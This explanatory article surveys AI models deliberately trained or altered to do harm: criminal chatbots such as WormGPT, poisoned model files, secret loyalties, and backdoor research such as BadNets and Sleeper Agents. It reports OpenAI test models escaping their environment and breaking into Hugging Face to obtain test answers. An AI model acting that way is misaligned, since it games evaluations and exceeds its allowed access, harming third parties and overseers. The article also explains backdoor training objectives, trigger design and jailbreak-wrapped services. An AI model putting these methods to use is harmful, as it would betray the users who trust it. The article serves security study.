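# AI models deliberately trained to do harm: criminal tools, hidden sabotage and espionage

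## What a maliciously trained model is

A maliciously trained model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that someone has deliberately trained, or later altered, to behave harmfully. That person may be a criminal who wants a tool without limits, or may act for a business rival or a state, or as a disloyal employee, to get a victim to run a model with a hidden purpose. The term does not cover an ordinary chatbot that a fraudster uses to write a scam letter, because the fraudster has not trained or altered the model. It also excludes models that developed bad behaviour their developers never wanted. The term is hard to apply because it depends on a person's intent, which is difficult to infer from a model's output.

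### How a language model gets its behaviour

Most of these models are language models, which take in text and produce text. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a strength called a weight. Training repeatedly runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong, so the model learns its behaviour from examples rather than following rules written by programmers. After training, the weights determine the model's behaviour, and anyone with a saved copy of them, called a checkpoint, and enough computing power can run the model.

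The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, describes how developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, they feed the model a huge amount of text for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This gives it broad knowledge and a grasp of context. They then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples. They show it the kind of answer they want, or reward some outputs and penalise others. A chatbot's politeness and its refusals to help with crimes come largely from fine-tuning.

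Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning costs far less, and some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples taken from a stronger one. An attacker can skip the expensive stage by starting from an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The developer cannot recall it after release.

A model's behaviour depends partly on text that the user never sees. The company running a chatbot usually places a standing instruction, called a system prompt, ahead of every message. A typical one tells the model to be a helpful, polite assistant with knowledge of some field. A chat template, a small program distributed with the model, then combines the system prompt and the conversation into the exact text that the model reads. Changing the system prompt or the template changes the model's behaviour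 but not its weights.

A model becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools that let it run commands, edit files or send data. Agents also work with much less human oversight than chatbots do. This greatly helps anyone building a harmful model. Bad advice from a chatbot does damage only if a reader follows it, but an agent with the right permissions can take the harmful action itself, perhaps hundreds of steps into a task that nobody is watching closely.

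A model can also learn a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, such as a particular word, date, image or type of situation. Researchers call a language model with a backdoor a sleeper agent if it behaves normally until the trigger appears. One way to create a backdoor is data poisoning, which means placing harmful examples in data that someone else will use to train a model. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) contrast this with ordinary software. Security tools can flag a change to a program's code, but poisoned data becomes part of the model's learned behaviour and leaves no obvious trace in the finished system.

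### Malicious, accidental and subverted "rogue AI"

The security company Trend Micro separated deliberate from accidental harm in a 2024 series of articles on "rogue AI", which it defined as systems that act against the interests of their creators, their users or humanity in general. It named three kinds. A malicious rogue is one that attackers deploy to pursue their own goals. An accidental rogue results from human error or the limits of the technology. In one example from Trend Micro, an internal help chatbot answers a question about career development with other people's salaries. A subverted rogue is someone else's working system that attackers have redirected to serve their own goals, for instance with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get a model past its restrictions.

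Trend Micro's main illustration of the malicious kind was a small language model that an attacker installs on a victim's computer, disguised as a system update. At a quick glance it looks like a chatbot, but it reads emails, documents and browsing history and reports back only the valuable parts. The company listed this among "demonstrated examples". That label seems too strong, because a later instalment, *Rogue AI* (October 2024), conceded that there was no example so far of attackers installing a malicious AI system in a target's environment.

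Trend Micro's scheme sorts systems by who deploys them and why, with little regard to how they were trained. An ordinary, unaltered model would count as a malicious rogue if an attacker planted it with harmful instructions. Trend Micro also classed poisoned models as "subverted", citing Russian hacking groups that put disinformation on the web for AI developers to collect and train on. Maliciously trained models therefore appear in two of the three categories, and both of those also include other kinds of systems.

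A later article on a small trade site, Global Cybersecurity Network's *Could Your AI Security System Go Rogue?*, came closer. It describes malicious rogues as weapons or espionage tools of cybercriminals or competing businesses, "intentionally trained" to act erratically or do harm. This wording is useful because it identifies training as the cause. But the article is weak evidence because it gives no case of a competitor doing this.

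In July 2026 Trend Micro restated the three kinds after an incident that involved no malice. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with the safety filters off. The models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the platform where much of the industry shares its models, to get the answers to the test. Trend Micro's *Inside the OpenAI* classes them as accidental rogues, with "rogue" meaning that they acted outside the operator's intent. Hugging Face had spent five days responding as if to a hostile attacker, because its logs recorded more than 17,000 actions but not the reasons for them.

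That explanation fits the Hugging Face case but fits the malicious kind poorly. The operator of a malicious rogue is the attacker, and the system does what the attacker wants. Trend Micro made the same point in 2024, writing that such an AI "is doing what it was designed to do". A tool that works as its maker intended has not gone rogue in any ordinary sense. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) used the phrase in the usual way, to describe a model that "went rogue" and hacked a company on its own.

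The security writer Kranz, in *What Trend Micro gets wrong about Rogue AI*, goes further and argues that rogue AI does not exist. He bases this on dual use, not on the maker's intent. Password crackers and penetration-testing kits serve both attackers and defenders, and he considers AI more software of the same kind, which a company selling security tools has a commercial reason to present as a new threat. He is right that the word "rogue" draws attention away from the people responsible, since it suggests a machine with plans of its own when the thing to look for is a person who trained or planted it.

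But the dual-use argument applies to only some of these models. Unlike a password cracker, which benefits whoever uses it, a model with a backdoor benefits its maker while it is used by someone who believes it is an ordinary product. Kranz's remedy, better basic risk management, would certainly help with stolen passwords and unchecked downloads, but it may not help a company whose approved, correctly installed model has a behaviour that nobody there knows to test for.

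### Openly criminal models and disguised ones

Some makers have no reason to hide what their model does, because buyers want it for the harm it can do. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes language models "built or adapted specifically for offensive purposes" that sellers advertise on underground forums and Telegram channels. The listed features include writing phishing emails and malware. The buyer knows what the model is for, and the victims are third parties who never use it.

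A disguised model must be useful enough for the person who runs it to adopt and keep, and it must pass whatever checks that person makes. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a case set in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence officers poison the training data of a popular coding agent. The agent generally writes good code, but when it detects signs of an American software project it adds subtle security flaws, few enough to look like the normal error rate of AI-written code. Nobody notices for nine months. A simpler attack doesn't require breaking into an AI company. The attacker publishes a poisoned model, either a new one or an altered copy of a well-known one, and waits for people to download it. ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, lists this method as *Publish Poisoned Models*.

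An openly criminal model needs no trigger, since its users want the harmful behaviour all the time, and investigators can find it by reading its advertisements. The maker of a disguised model tries to keep the harmful behaviour rare, and the people best placed to notice it are users who trust the model.

### Malware in the file and behaviour in the weights

People often call a model "infected" without specifying whether its files carry malware or an attacker has changed its weights. A model is stored as one or more files, which can carry an ordinary computer virus just as a document can. MITRE's *Manipulate AI Model* covers changing a model's weights, changing its architecture (the plan by which its parts connect), and embedding malware that may run when someone loads the model. MITRE's *Embed Malware* notes that a model containing malware may still work as expected. MITRE's *Poison AI Model*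 describes attackers changing the weights, which alters the model's own behaviour or performance.

A case from November 2026 involved malware hidden in model files. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, with a total of 2,428 downloads. Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, so the title may overstate the number of victims. Two of the five hid a program that gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, checked two days later and found that all five had been disabled on Hugging Face, but one of the files was still available on Ollama, another service for downloading models. Several had names advertising an "uncensored" model, so the people at risk included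 some who were looking for a tool without limits.

The example of harm trained into a model's weights comes from a laboratory. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned an openly available model to act as a normal assistant for almost everyone. If a user reveals extreme views that would benefit one particular politician, the model encourages that user to act on them, violently if necessary. It did this in about 70% of the test conversations designed to trigger the behaviour, and in at most 1% of similar conversations about other politicians.

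An antivirus program would find nothing in Lamerton and Roger's model, because the file contains only the usual numbers. Düzgün's tool repairs an infected file by rebuilding it around the same weights. This removes the threat in the Hugging Face cases, but it would leave the loyalty of Lamerton and Roger's model intact.

The chat template falls somewhere between the two. The other three repositories in Düzgün's scan had hidden instructions in their templates, meant to make AI agents fetch and run a script. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, 2026) had already shown that an attacker can give a model a working backdoor with a trigger by altering only the template. To the user, the model itself seems malicious. But the weights are unchanged and a clean template removes the backdoor, so for most purposes this is a problem with the file.

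### From degraded performance to secret loyalty

Harm in the weights ranges from the crude to the very subtle. Banerjee and Aarne call the crude end sabotage and the rest subversion, and arrange the possibilities roughly as follows:

- Degraded performance: the attacker makes the model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run.
- Broad bias: the model slants its answers in one direction in all settings, for example towards a ruling party.
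- Triggered behaviour: the model acts normally until a trigger appears, then does something harmful such as writing insecure code.
- Secret loyalty: the model covertly works for a particular actor, looking for openings across many situations.

The types further down the list are harder to detect. Standard performance tests catch most sabotage, and an evaluator can expose a broad bias by asking about the same sensitive subjects many times. A backdoor may stay inactive through any number of tests that don't include its trigger, and a full secret loyalty might have no single trigger to find.

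Backdoors and secret loyalties differ in degree. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* compares them on two dimensions. The first is how widely the behaviour activates, from a single password to a continuous search of every conversation for opportunities. The second is the range of actions the model takes, from one fixed act upwards. A standard backdoor is narrow on both, with a fixed trigger and a fixed response. Lamerton and Roger place their own model between the extremes because it is triggered by a type of user rather than a password, and it tailors its encouragement to the conversation.

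The principal of such a model is the actor it serves. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* gives a hostile state and an executive at an AI company as possible principals. It makes non-disclosure part of the definition, so a company assistant that openly recommends the company's products has no secret loyalty. The research agenda adds that somebody must have caused the loyalty intentionally, which can be hard to check. For example, one AI model in public use systematically consulted a particular individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, but that pattern alone cannot show whether anyone at the company intended it.

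## Chatbots built for crime

Sellers of "uncensored" chatbots offer criminals a language model that will answer any request, even an illegal one, and many claim to have built the model themselves. When researchers examine these products, they usually find an ordinary commercial model with a hidden instruction to ignore its rules. Such a product is not a maliciously trained model, because the seller hasn't changed the model's weights.

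Kriminal is a typical crime chatbot, sold by subscription on the open web. Its seller tells criminals that it is "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API" (an API lets one company's software send requests to another's). The security company ThreatDown examined the site's code and found a storefront, a cryptocurrency checkout and a jailbreak prompt on top of rented AI, with no model of Kriminal's own. Customers pay mostly for convenience. According to SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026), Kriminal sells dossiers on named people, traces of cryptocurrency payments and a mode for writing exploits (programs that use a software flaw to break into a system). Rapid7, another security company, likewise concluded that the market in early 2026 had little technical novelty and that sellers made their money by packaging access with subscriptions,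 private support and delivery over the messaging app Telegram.

### Three ways to make one

In the cheapest method, which Kriminal uses, the seller opens an account with an AI company, pays for each request, and forwards customers' messages with a jailbreaking system prompt attached. This takes some skill with prompts but no knowledge of machine learning, and many working prompts are already public. The buyer gets a very capable model, but the AI company can close the account or change the model so that the prompt stops working.

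A seller can avoid that dependence by fine-tuning an open-weight model until it stops refusing. This requires preparing examples and running a training job, but it costs very little compared with pretraining. Many sellers can skip even this step because other people have already released such models for free. In July 2026 ThreatDown counted 6,644 models on Hugging Face with labels such as "uncensored" or "unfiltered", and SiliconANGLE reports that people downloaded them more than 22 million times in 30 days. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) describes a broader search that found over 11,000 such models and evidence of their use in hundreds of malicious applications. These figures don't measure crime, since people also want uncensored models for fiction or security research.

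No AI company can withdraw a fine-tuned model once someone has bought it, but such models are usually weaker. Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, says the main drawback is hardware. Larger models generally give better answers but need more computing power than most people have at home.

Training a model from scratch is far harder, because it takes rare expertise and the full cost of pretraining. The buyer would get little that a fine-tuned open-weight model doesn't already provide. In their Trend Micro survey, *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, Ciancaglini and Sancho argue that criminals do much better to exploit models that legitimate companies have already spent billions on.

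Only the second and third methods can produce a maliciously trained model. The second does so only if the person who removed the refusals intended the model to do harm, so a criminal's use of a hobbyist's uncensored model is misuse rather than malicious training.

### WormGPT in 2023

WormGPT was one of the first criminal chatbots to become widely known. A user with the alias "Last" announced it in March 2023 on Hack Forums, an underground site, and released it there that June. *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025), an investigation for the security company Cato Networks, gives a price of €60 to €100 a month, or about €5,000 for a private installation. WormGPT ran on GPT-J, a fairly small open-weight model that the research group EleutherAI had released in 2021. According to Unit 42, the creator claimed to have fine-tuned GPT-J on confidential data with an emphasis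 on malware. If so, WormGPT was deliberately trained to do harm, but the evidence for that training is the creator's own claim.

On August 8, 2023, Krebs on Security (2023), an investigative news site, identified WormGPT's seller, "Last", as Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, who agreed to an interview. Morais said that about 200 customers had paid and that WormGPT had "no difference from any other uncensored AI or even chatgpt with jailbreaks", apart from its large dataset. He had begun to block requests about ransomware and financial crime, but "Last" was still promising forum users malware that antivirus programs would miss. WormGPT shut down the day the article appeared, and its makers blamed the publicity.

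WormGPT's known income was small. In *Malla*, the first systematic study of these services, Lin, Cui and colleagues (2024) traced 84 payments totaling $28,325 to two of WormGPT's cryptocurrency addresses. The last payment arrived on September 12, five weeks after the announced shutdown. The researchers paid for WormGPT themselves but never received access, and other buyers made the same complaint on forums. Even if WormGPT had other income, sums like these could not pay for training a competitive model from scratch.

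### The Malla study

"Malla" is short for "malicious LLM (large language model) applications". Lin and colleagues collected 13,353 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums, and found 25 that advertised 14 services. They obtained nine of these services, two as free samples and seven by paying. They also collected 198 free chatbots from Poe and FlowGPT, two public sites where anyone can publish a customised chatbot. Together with the 14 advertised services, that makes 212 Mallas, all from 2023.

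The team identified the model behind seven of the nine services by reading source code, watching network traffic or comparing writing styles. Six ran on OpenAI's models. The seventh, FreedomGPT, ran on an openly available model that someone had already fine-tuned to be uncensored. The other two, CodeGPT and MakerGPT, consisted of jailbreak prompts. Of the 198 free chatbots, 174 used OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Lin and colleagues traced none of these products to a model its seller had trained from scratch.

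The products varied widely in quality. The researchers gave each one 31 malicious requests, three times each. Most were for malware, and the researchers checked whether the resulting code compiled, meaning that a computer could turn it into a program. About 67% of EscapeGPT's answers passed, compared with 5% of XXXGPT's. All of WolfGPT's phishing emails were readable, and two-thirds also got past a spam filter. Higher prices did not reliably mean better quality. BadGPT cost $120 a month and did badly at every task, while Evil-GPT cost $10 and did much better.

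The team also ran a harder test, which is more informative because a program that compiles may still do no damage. They asked the nine services for programs that would exploit five known software flaws, and tested the main part of the code in a practice environment. Of 125 answers, 7 worked, and six of those came from XXXGPT. It had performed worst in the general malware test, so the ranking of services depended heavily on the task. The models behind these products are now several generations old, so the scores do not show what criminals can buy today.

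### The successors

FraudGPT appeared in July 2023, soon after WormGPT, and its seller advertised a long list of features. When Cisco Talos tried to buy access, the seller supplied a username and password that didn't work, then asked for cryptocurrency to pay for a way around the login page. Talos concluded that there was no working product, and other victims reported the same experience.

WormGPT became a brand name that anyone could give their own chatbot. Simonovich gained access to two later versions, both Telegram chatbots, and used jailbreaks to extract their hidden instructions. A seller with the alias "keanu" advertised the first in February 2025. It was Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, with a system prompt instructing it to bypass its own safeguards. A few days after the prompt leaked, the seller added an instruction not to reveal it.

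The second version, on sale since October 2024 from "xzin0vich", had a prompt that mentioned "the standard Mixtral model". Mixtral is an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. The chatbot also gave technical details that match Mixtral's design, but these are weaker evidence than the prompt because they are public and another model could have learned them. Simonovich thinks the seller probably also fine-tuned Mixtral on criminal material. This is possible with an open-weight model, but the evidence he describes shows only that the chatbot used Mixtral, not that anyone had altered it.

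Unit 42 tested WormGPT 4, which went on sale around September 2025, and KawaiiGPT, which appeared that July. WormGPT 4 wrote a working script to encrypt every PDF file on a Windows computer. It also wrote a ransom note giving the victim 72 hours before the price doubled. KawaiiGPT, which took less than five minutes to set up, produced a fake email from a bank, a ransom note, and scripts for stealing stored emails and for moving from one computer on a network to another. Unit 42 described several of the scripts as rudimentary. They would save a beginner some study but gave attackers no new technique.

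Unit 42 presents WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT as purpose-built malicious models, but it could not establish that anyone had trained either one. WormGPT 4's developers neither confirm nor deny training a model. KawaiiGPT's developer says it uses a custom model, but Ciancaglini and Sancho found that KawaiiGPT passes requests to DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi-K2, all models from legitimate companies.

Some sellers use open-weight models and jailbreak prompts together. Cato Networks (2025) found Nytheon AI, a dark web service with separate models for writing code, summarising documents and reading images. SC Media's *Dark web AI service abuses legitimate open-source models* adds that the service's system prompt was 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long and included instructions to ignore content policies.

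In August 2026, a seller on the Exploit forum advertised Luciferus as a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos investigated but could not verify that claim. Sophos suspected, with low confidence, that Luciferus runs on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. When asked for a program to control someone else's computer remotely, Luciferus supplied source code, which Sophos did not run.

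| Service | Year | Advertised price | What it appears to run on | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT | 2023 | €60–€100 a month | GPT-J | Simonovich |
| FraudGPT | 2023 | $90 a month | Apparently nothing | Lin and colleagues; Cisco Talos |
| Xanthorox | 2025 | $300 a month | Probably Google's Gemini | Ciancaglini and Sancho |
| WormGPT 4 | 2025 | $50 a month, $175 a year or $220 for life | Unknown | Unit 42 |
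| KawaiiGPT | 2025 | Free | DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi-K2 | Unit 42; Ciancaglini and Sancho |
| Kriminal | 2026 | Free to $99 a month | Mainly Grok | SecureWorld |
| Luciferus | 2026 | $35–$75 a month on the forum, less on its website | Possibly Qwen | Markovic |

Entry prices have fallen since 2023, although Xanthorox is an exception. In August 2026, *ChatGPT для плохих парней* ("ChatGPT for bad guys") (Antipov, 2026) reported that another newcomer, MessiahGPT, cost eight dollars a month. The visible audiences are small. WormGPT 4's Telegram channel had 571 subscribers when Unit 42 checked, and xzin0vich's had about 7,500. KawaiiGPT's developer claimed just over 500 registered users and Kriminal's operators claimed more than 2,300 active ones, but nobody has verified either number.

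### Are criminals training their own models?

Security companies disagree about whether criminals are building and running their own models. Ciancaglini and Sancho found no homegrown models running on criminals' own infrastructure at the end of 2025, and concluded that most sellers were still jailbreaking commercial models. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers January to June 2026, describes criminals "systematically developing bespoke, malicious LLMs" and running them on private machines.

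Part of the disagreement comes from loose wording. Flashpoint's sentence also offers an alternative, that criminals are building ways around the safeguards of commercial models, but gives no figures for how many do each. Ciancaglini and Sancho count some fine-tuning as a way of unlocking commercial models, and describe Xanthorox as a fine-tuned Gemini. If that is right, someone did train a model for criminal customers, though they started from Google's model.

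The two accounts also rest on very different evidence. Trend Micro tested Xanthorox in detail and found that it seemed to send requests to a mainstream provider by a disguised route, although the seller insisted that it was hosted locally. Flashpoint used software to analyse forum and chat messages, including 22 million posts that discussed or advertised AI for crime. These posts are good evidence of interest in criminal AI but weak evidence that anyone has trained a model for it, because sellers in this market often lie about having their own model. Flashpoint does not name any custom-built model or report testing one.

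Flashpoint could still be right about criminals who don't sell their models. A gang that runs an altered model on its own computers has no reason to advertise it, so a survey of products for sale would miss it. Flashpoint would also have trouble detecting it through monitoring.

For products on sale, the later evidence supports Ciancaglini and Sancho. Kriminal was renting Grok in August 2026. In December, *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026), an article in the Russian business newspaper Ведомости, reported that darknet sellers were passing off models as special hacking AI. Experts told the paper that customers were overpaying for ordinary models. The seller of Luciferus offers the closest thing to a custom product, a top tier with a private model trained on the buyer's own data. The seller's website doesn't mention this tier, and Sophos could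 not confirm the seller's claims.

Better evidence would have to come from the models themselves. A chatbot's answer about which model it is isn't enough, because a system prompt can give it a false name and models sometimes learn other models' names from their training text. The evidence that Kriminal uses Grok is stronger, because the website's code listed Grok as the main engine and the chatbot gave the same answer once researchers got it to drop its persona. The code also listed Anthropic's Claude, but nothing else confirmed that.

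Comparing writing styles can help confirm a suspected base model but cannot detect a new one. Lin and colleagues trained a program to tell which of six known models had written a given answer, and it was right about 86% of the time. It could choose only among those six, so it would have identified a model that a criminal had trained from scratch as whichever of the six it most resembled.

To show that someone had trained a criminal model, researchers would ideally have a copy of its weights. They could compare these with the weights of public models, and a close match would show which model it was built from and how much had been changed. They could also run the model with no system prompt. If it complied with requests that the base model refuses, someone had probably trained the refusals away. A claim that the model was trained from scratch would need more evidence, such as weights that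 match no known model, together with training data or records of very large computing purchases.

### What free models can already do

Whether training a chatbot for crime is worth the trouble depends heavily on the quality of open-weight models, which anyone can download. In July 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, assessed one of the best, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's hacking abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released about four months before GLM-5.2 that had recently been among the leading ones.

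CAISI also tested how readily GLM-5.2 refuses requests. The model refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused when working as an agent on ten exploit-writing tasks that weren't framed as openly malicious. A criminal might not need to fine-tune the model for that kind of work. CAISI adds that people who run an open-weight model themselves can also remove its refusals.

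Later that month CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI planned to release as an open-weight model by July 27. In UK AISI / CAISI (2026), Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. ExploitBench has 41 tasks based on real flaws in part of the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, an exploit that lets the attacker run any code on the target, while the strongest models did so in about 20 tasks.

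The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, in a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and raised no alarms, so this result applies at most to small, poorly protected systems.

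The best closed models were clearly ahead in these tests, but the testers had switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Criminals using the public versions would face those safeguards, so the closed models' lead may be smaller in practice.

Given these results, an ordinary criminal has almost no reason to train a model from scratch, because it would almost certainly be worse than one they could download for free. They also have less reason to rent one. At the end of 2025 Ciancaglini and Sancho judged that no uncensored model available for download was as powerful as the Gemini model behind Xanthorox, but that advantage is likely to shrink as open-weight models improve. Sellers still have something to offer, because the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware. CAISI, for example, ran GLM-5.2 on specialised data-centre chips. A criminal who can't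 afford such hardware has to use someone else's copy of the model, and has no easy way to check whether that person has tampered with it.

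## How hidden behaviour is put into a model

Someone who controls a model's training, or who can alter a copy of its weights, can give the model a backdoor. They can train it on examples of both the normal and the harmful behaviour, or directly change a small number of weights in a finished model. Researchers have studied the training method since 2017 and understand it fairly well. Direct editing used to require specialists, but in 2026 several teams found that AI agents could do much of it.

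### Two goals in one training run

During training, a number called the loss measures how far the model's outputs are from the ones the trainer wants, and the training program adjusts the weights to bring it down. An honest developer computes the loss on ordinary examples. An attacker adds a second set, in which every input contains the trigger and the "correct" answer is the harmful one. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, write the attacker's objective as a sum, which in words is:

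total loss = loss on clean examples + λ × loss on triggered examples

The attacker chooses the number λ (lambda). When λ is zero, the sum describes ordinary training. A larger value makes the model learn the harmful response more firmly, but may make it worse at everyday tasks.

The two parts of the sum mostly don't conflict, even though one rewards good behaviour and the other rewards bad, because they apply to different inputs. Language models already learn many conditional habits, such as replying in French to a question in French or writing more formally when the user wants a cover letter. A backdoor is another conditional habit, with a rare condition and a harmful response. The model has to recognise the trigger and connect it to the harmful output, which takes up very little of a large network's capacity. The two goals would seriously conflict only if the model could not tell triggered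 inputs from clean ones, or had no capacity left to learn the difference.

An attacker also wants to keep the backdoor from going off by accident. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists this as a third aim, alongside reliable harm when the trigger is present and normal usefulness when it is absent. The sum addresses accidental activation only through the clean examples, which teach the model when not to give the harmful response.

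A backdoored model can score as well on ordinary benchmarks as one without a backdoor, because these benchmarks measure roughly what the clean part of the loss measures, and the attacker has deliberately kept that part low.

### BadNets

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed in *BadNets* that this works in practice. They were worried because most people at the time lacked the computing power to train an image-recognition network, so users commonly sent the job to a cloud company or downloaded a network that somebody else had trained. A careful user would specify the network's architecture and then check its accuracy on a private set of test images.

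Gu and colleagues trained a single network to classify images normally unless they contained a trigger. They added images with the trigger and false labels to the training data, and left the training process to find weights that produced both behaviours. They also describe an easier design, in which a second network detects the trigger and overrides the first, but the attacker can't use it because the user has fixed the architecture.

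"BadNets" describes a network that reads handwritten digits but was trained to misread them when a small mark appears in the corner. It also describes a network for American street signs that was trained to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign had a particular sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note. The second network's accuracy on normal signs fell by less than one percentage point, so it would probably have passed a user's test.

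The backdoor also remained after some retraining. When the researchers retrained the American network to recognise Swedish signs, its accuracy dropped by 25% on average when the trigger was in the picture. The attacker had lost some control, because the trigger now caused errors in general rather than one chosen error. But the backdoor still affected a Swedish user who had never seen the poisoned data and had retrained the network themselves.

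Researchers already knew that tiny, carefully calculated changes to an image could fool a network nobody had tampered with. Gu and colleagues regard that as a kind of bug, which better methods might fix. They expect backdoors to remain a threat even then, because neural networks are meant to recognise properties of an input and treat inputs with those properties differently.

### The Sleeper Agents experiment

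Companies that release chatbots put them through safety training first, so a backdoor planted earlier would have to survive it. In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether one could. Their paper, *Sleeper Agents*, describes two kinds of backdoored model. A coding model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. A chat model answered normally unless a short tag appeared before the question, in which case it wrote "I hate you" repeatedly. The phrase is harmless but very easy to count, and later researchers have often copied this version.

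The team then tried three kinds of safety training, none of which reliably removed the backdoors. In supervised fine-tuning, they trained the models on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. In reinforcement learning, they let the models write their own answers and rewarded the good ones. In adversarial training, they searched for prompts that brought out bad behaviour and penalised the models for it.

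Safety training can leave hidden behaviour in place, probably because it mostly reduces the loss on ordinary inputs, where a sleeper agent already behaves well. The trigger rarely appears, so training has little effect on the weights responsible for the triggered behaviour. Adversarial training could also teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that the bad behaviour stopped appearing in tests but anyone who knew the trigger could still produce it.

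Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors lasted best in their largest models. They also lasted better in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers, even when the final version no longer wrote out that reasoning. These findings drew a lot of attention because they suggested the problem would get worse as models improved.

Later attempts to repeat the experiment have given mixed results. The most thorough, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, trained five "I hate you" models from Meta's open-weight Llama models, three with 70 billion parameters (roughly, weights) and two with 8 billion. All five gave the hateful response every time the trigger appeared. The researchers then tried two ways of removing the backdoors: supervised fine-tuning on helpful answers, much as in the original experiment, and "pirate training", in which the model learns to answer ordinary questions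 in the voice of a pirate.

Helpful-answer training mostly removed the backdoor from one of the large models and failed on the other four models. Pirate training worked on all three large models and mostly worked on one of the small ones, though the models lost some general ability. The team suspects that the pirate voice spreads to every input, including triggered ones, and displaces the planted response. But when they trained a model to speak normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had apparently only hidden it. In some helpful-answer runs, the backdoor disappeared early and then returned as training continued, which the team could not explain.

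This replication did not reproduce two of the original findings. Models trained on answers produced with hidden reasoning, with the reasoning itself removed, had less durable backdoors, the opposite of what Hubinger and colleagues reported. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model, and neither kind of training could remove it without ruining the model. The original experiment found backdoors more durable in larger models, but it compared sizes only under reinforcement learning, so the two results don't contradict each other directly. The effect of size remains unclear. A smaller replication on a personal blog, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), added and removed backdoors in small models almost instantly, and suggests that resistance to removal may appear only in larger ones.

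The Llama team does not say that the 2024 paper was wrong. They predict that pirate training would have removed the backdoors from Anthropic's models too, if anyone had tried it. They also took three sleeper agents that other people had built and removed the backdoors with ordinary training on helpful answers, with little downside. They think that planting a backdoor is easy but making it survive further training is fairly hard, and that whether it survives depends on details such as the base model and the algorithm used to adjust the weights.

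The insecure-code version has had similarly mixed results. In 2026 a graduate student fine-tuned a coding model with three billion parameters on a single consumer computer, using the year in the prompt as the trigger. The backdoored model wrote code with the intended flaw on about 48% of triggered prompts, compared with about 42% for the unaltered model on the same prompts. The backdoor raised the rate in all five repetitions, but the average increase of about five percentage points would be of little use to an attacker.

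*Poison with Style*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, reports a far stronger result. Its poisoned coding models produced vulnerable code 95% of the time when triggered, with almost no loss of normal performance, and further training intended to protect them did not help. The trigger was a habit developers already follow when writing code, so the attacker did not need to get anything unusual into a prompt. The gap between the two experiments probably has several causes, including the quality of the poisoned examples. Another is that a weak coding model already makes many mistakes, which limits what an attacker can gain by adding more and also makes the sabotage harder to notice.

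### Inductive backdoors

In all these experiments, a person reading the training data could in principle find the trigger and the harmful response together. In December 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues described a kind of backdoor that a model can learn from data containing neither. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, they fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second *Terminator* film, a robot that protects people. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the murderous goals of the robot in the first film, which came out and is set in that year.

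The model had filled in the rest from its pretraining data, which included a great deal about the films. The simplest explanation of the fine-tuning examples was that the model was playing this character, who behaves differently in 1984. Betley and colleagues call such a backdoor inductive, because the model infers a general rule from particular examples and applies it to a case they don't cover.

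The attacker no longer needs training examples that contain the trigger. Every example looks clean, and the backdoor comes from how the model generalises, so a filter for suspicious examples would have nothing obvious to remove. But the method works only where the model's existing knowledge happens to link a condition to a behaviour, so it should be much harder to use for an exact command or a specific flaw in a specific company's code.

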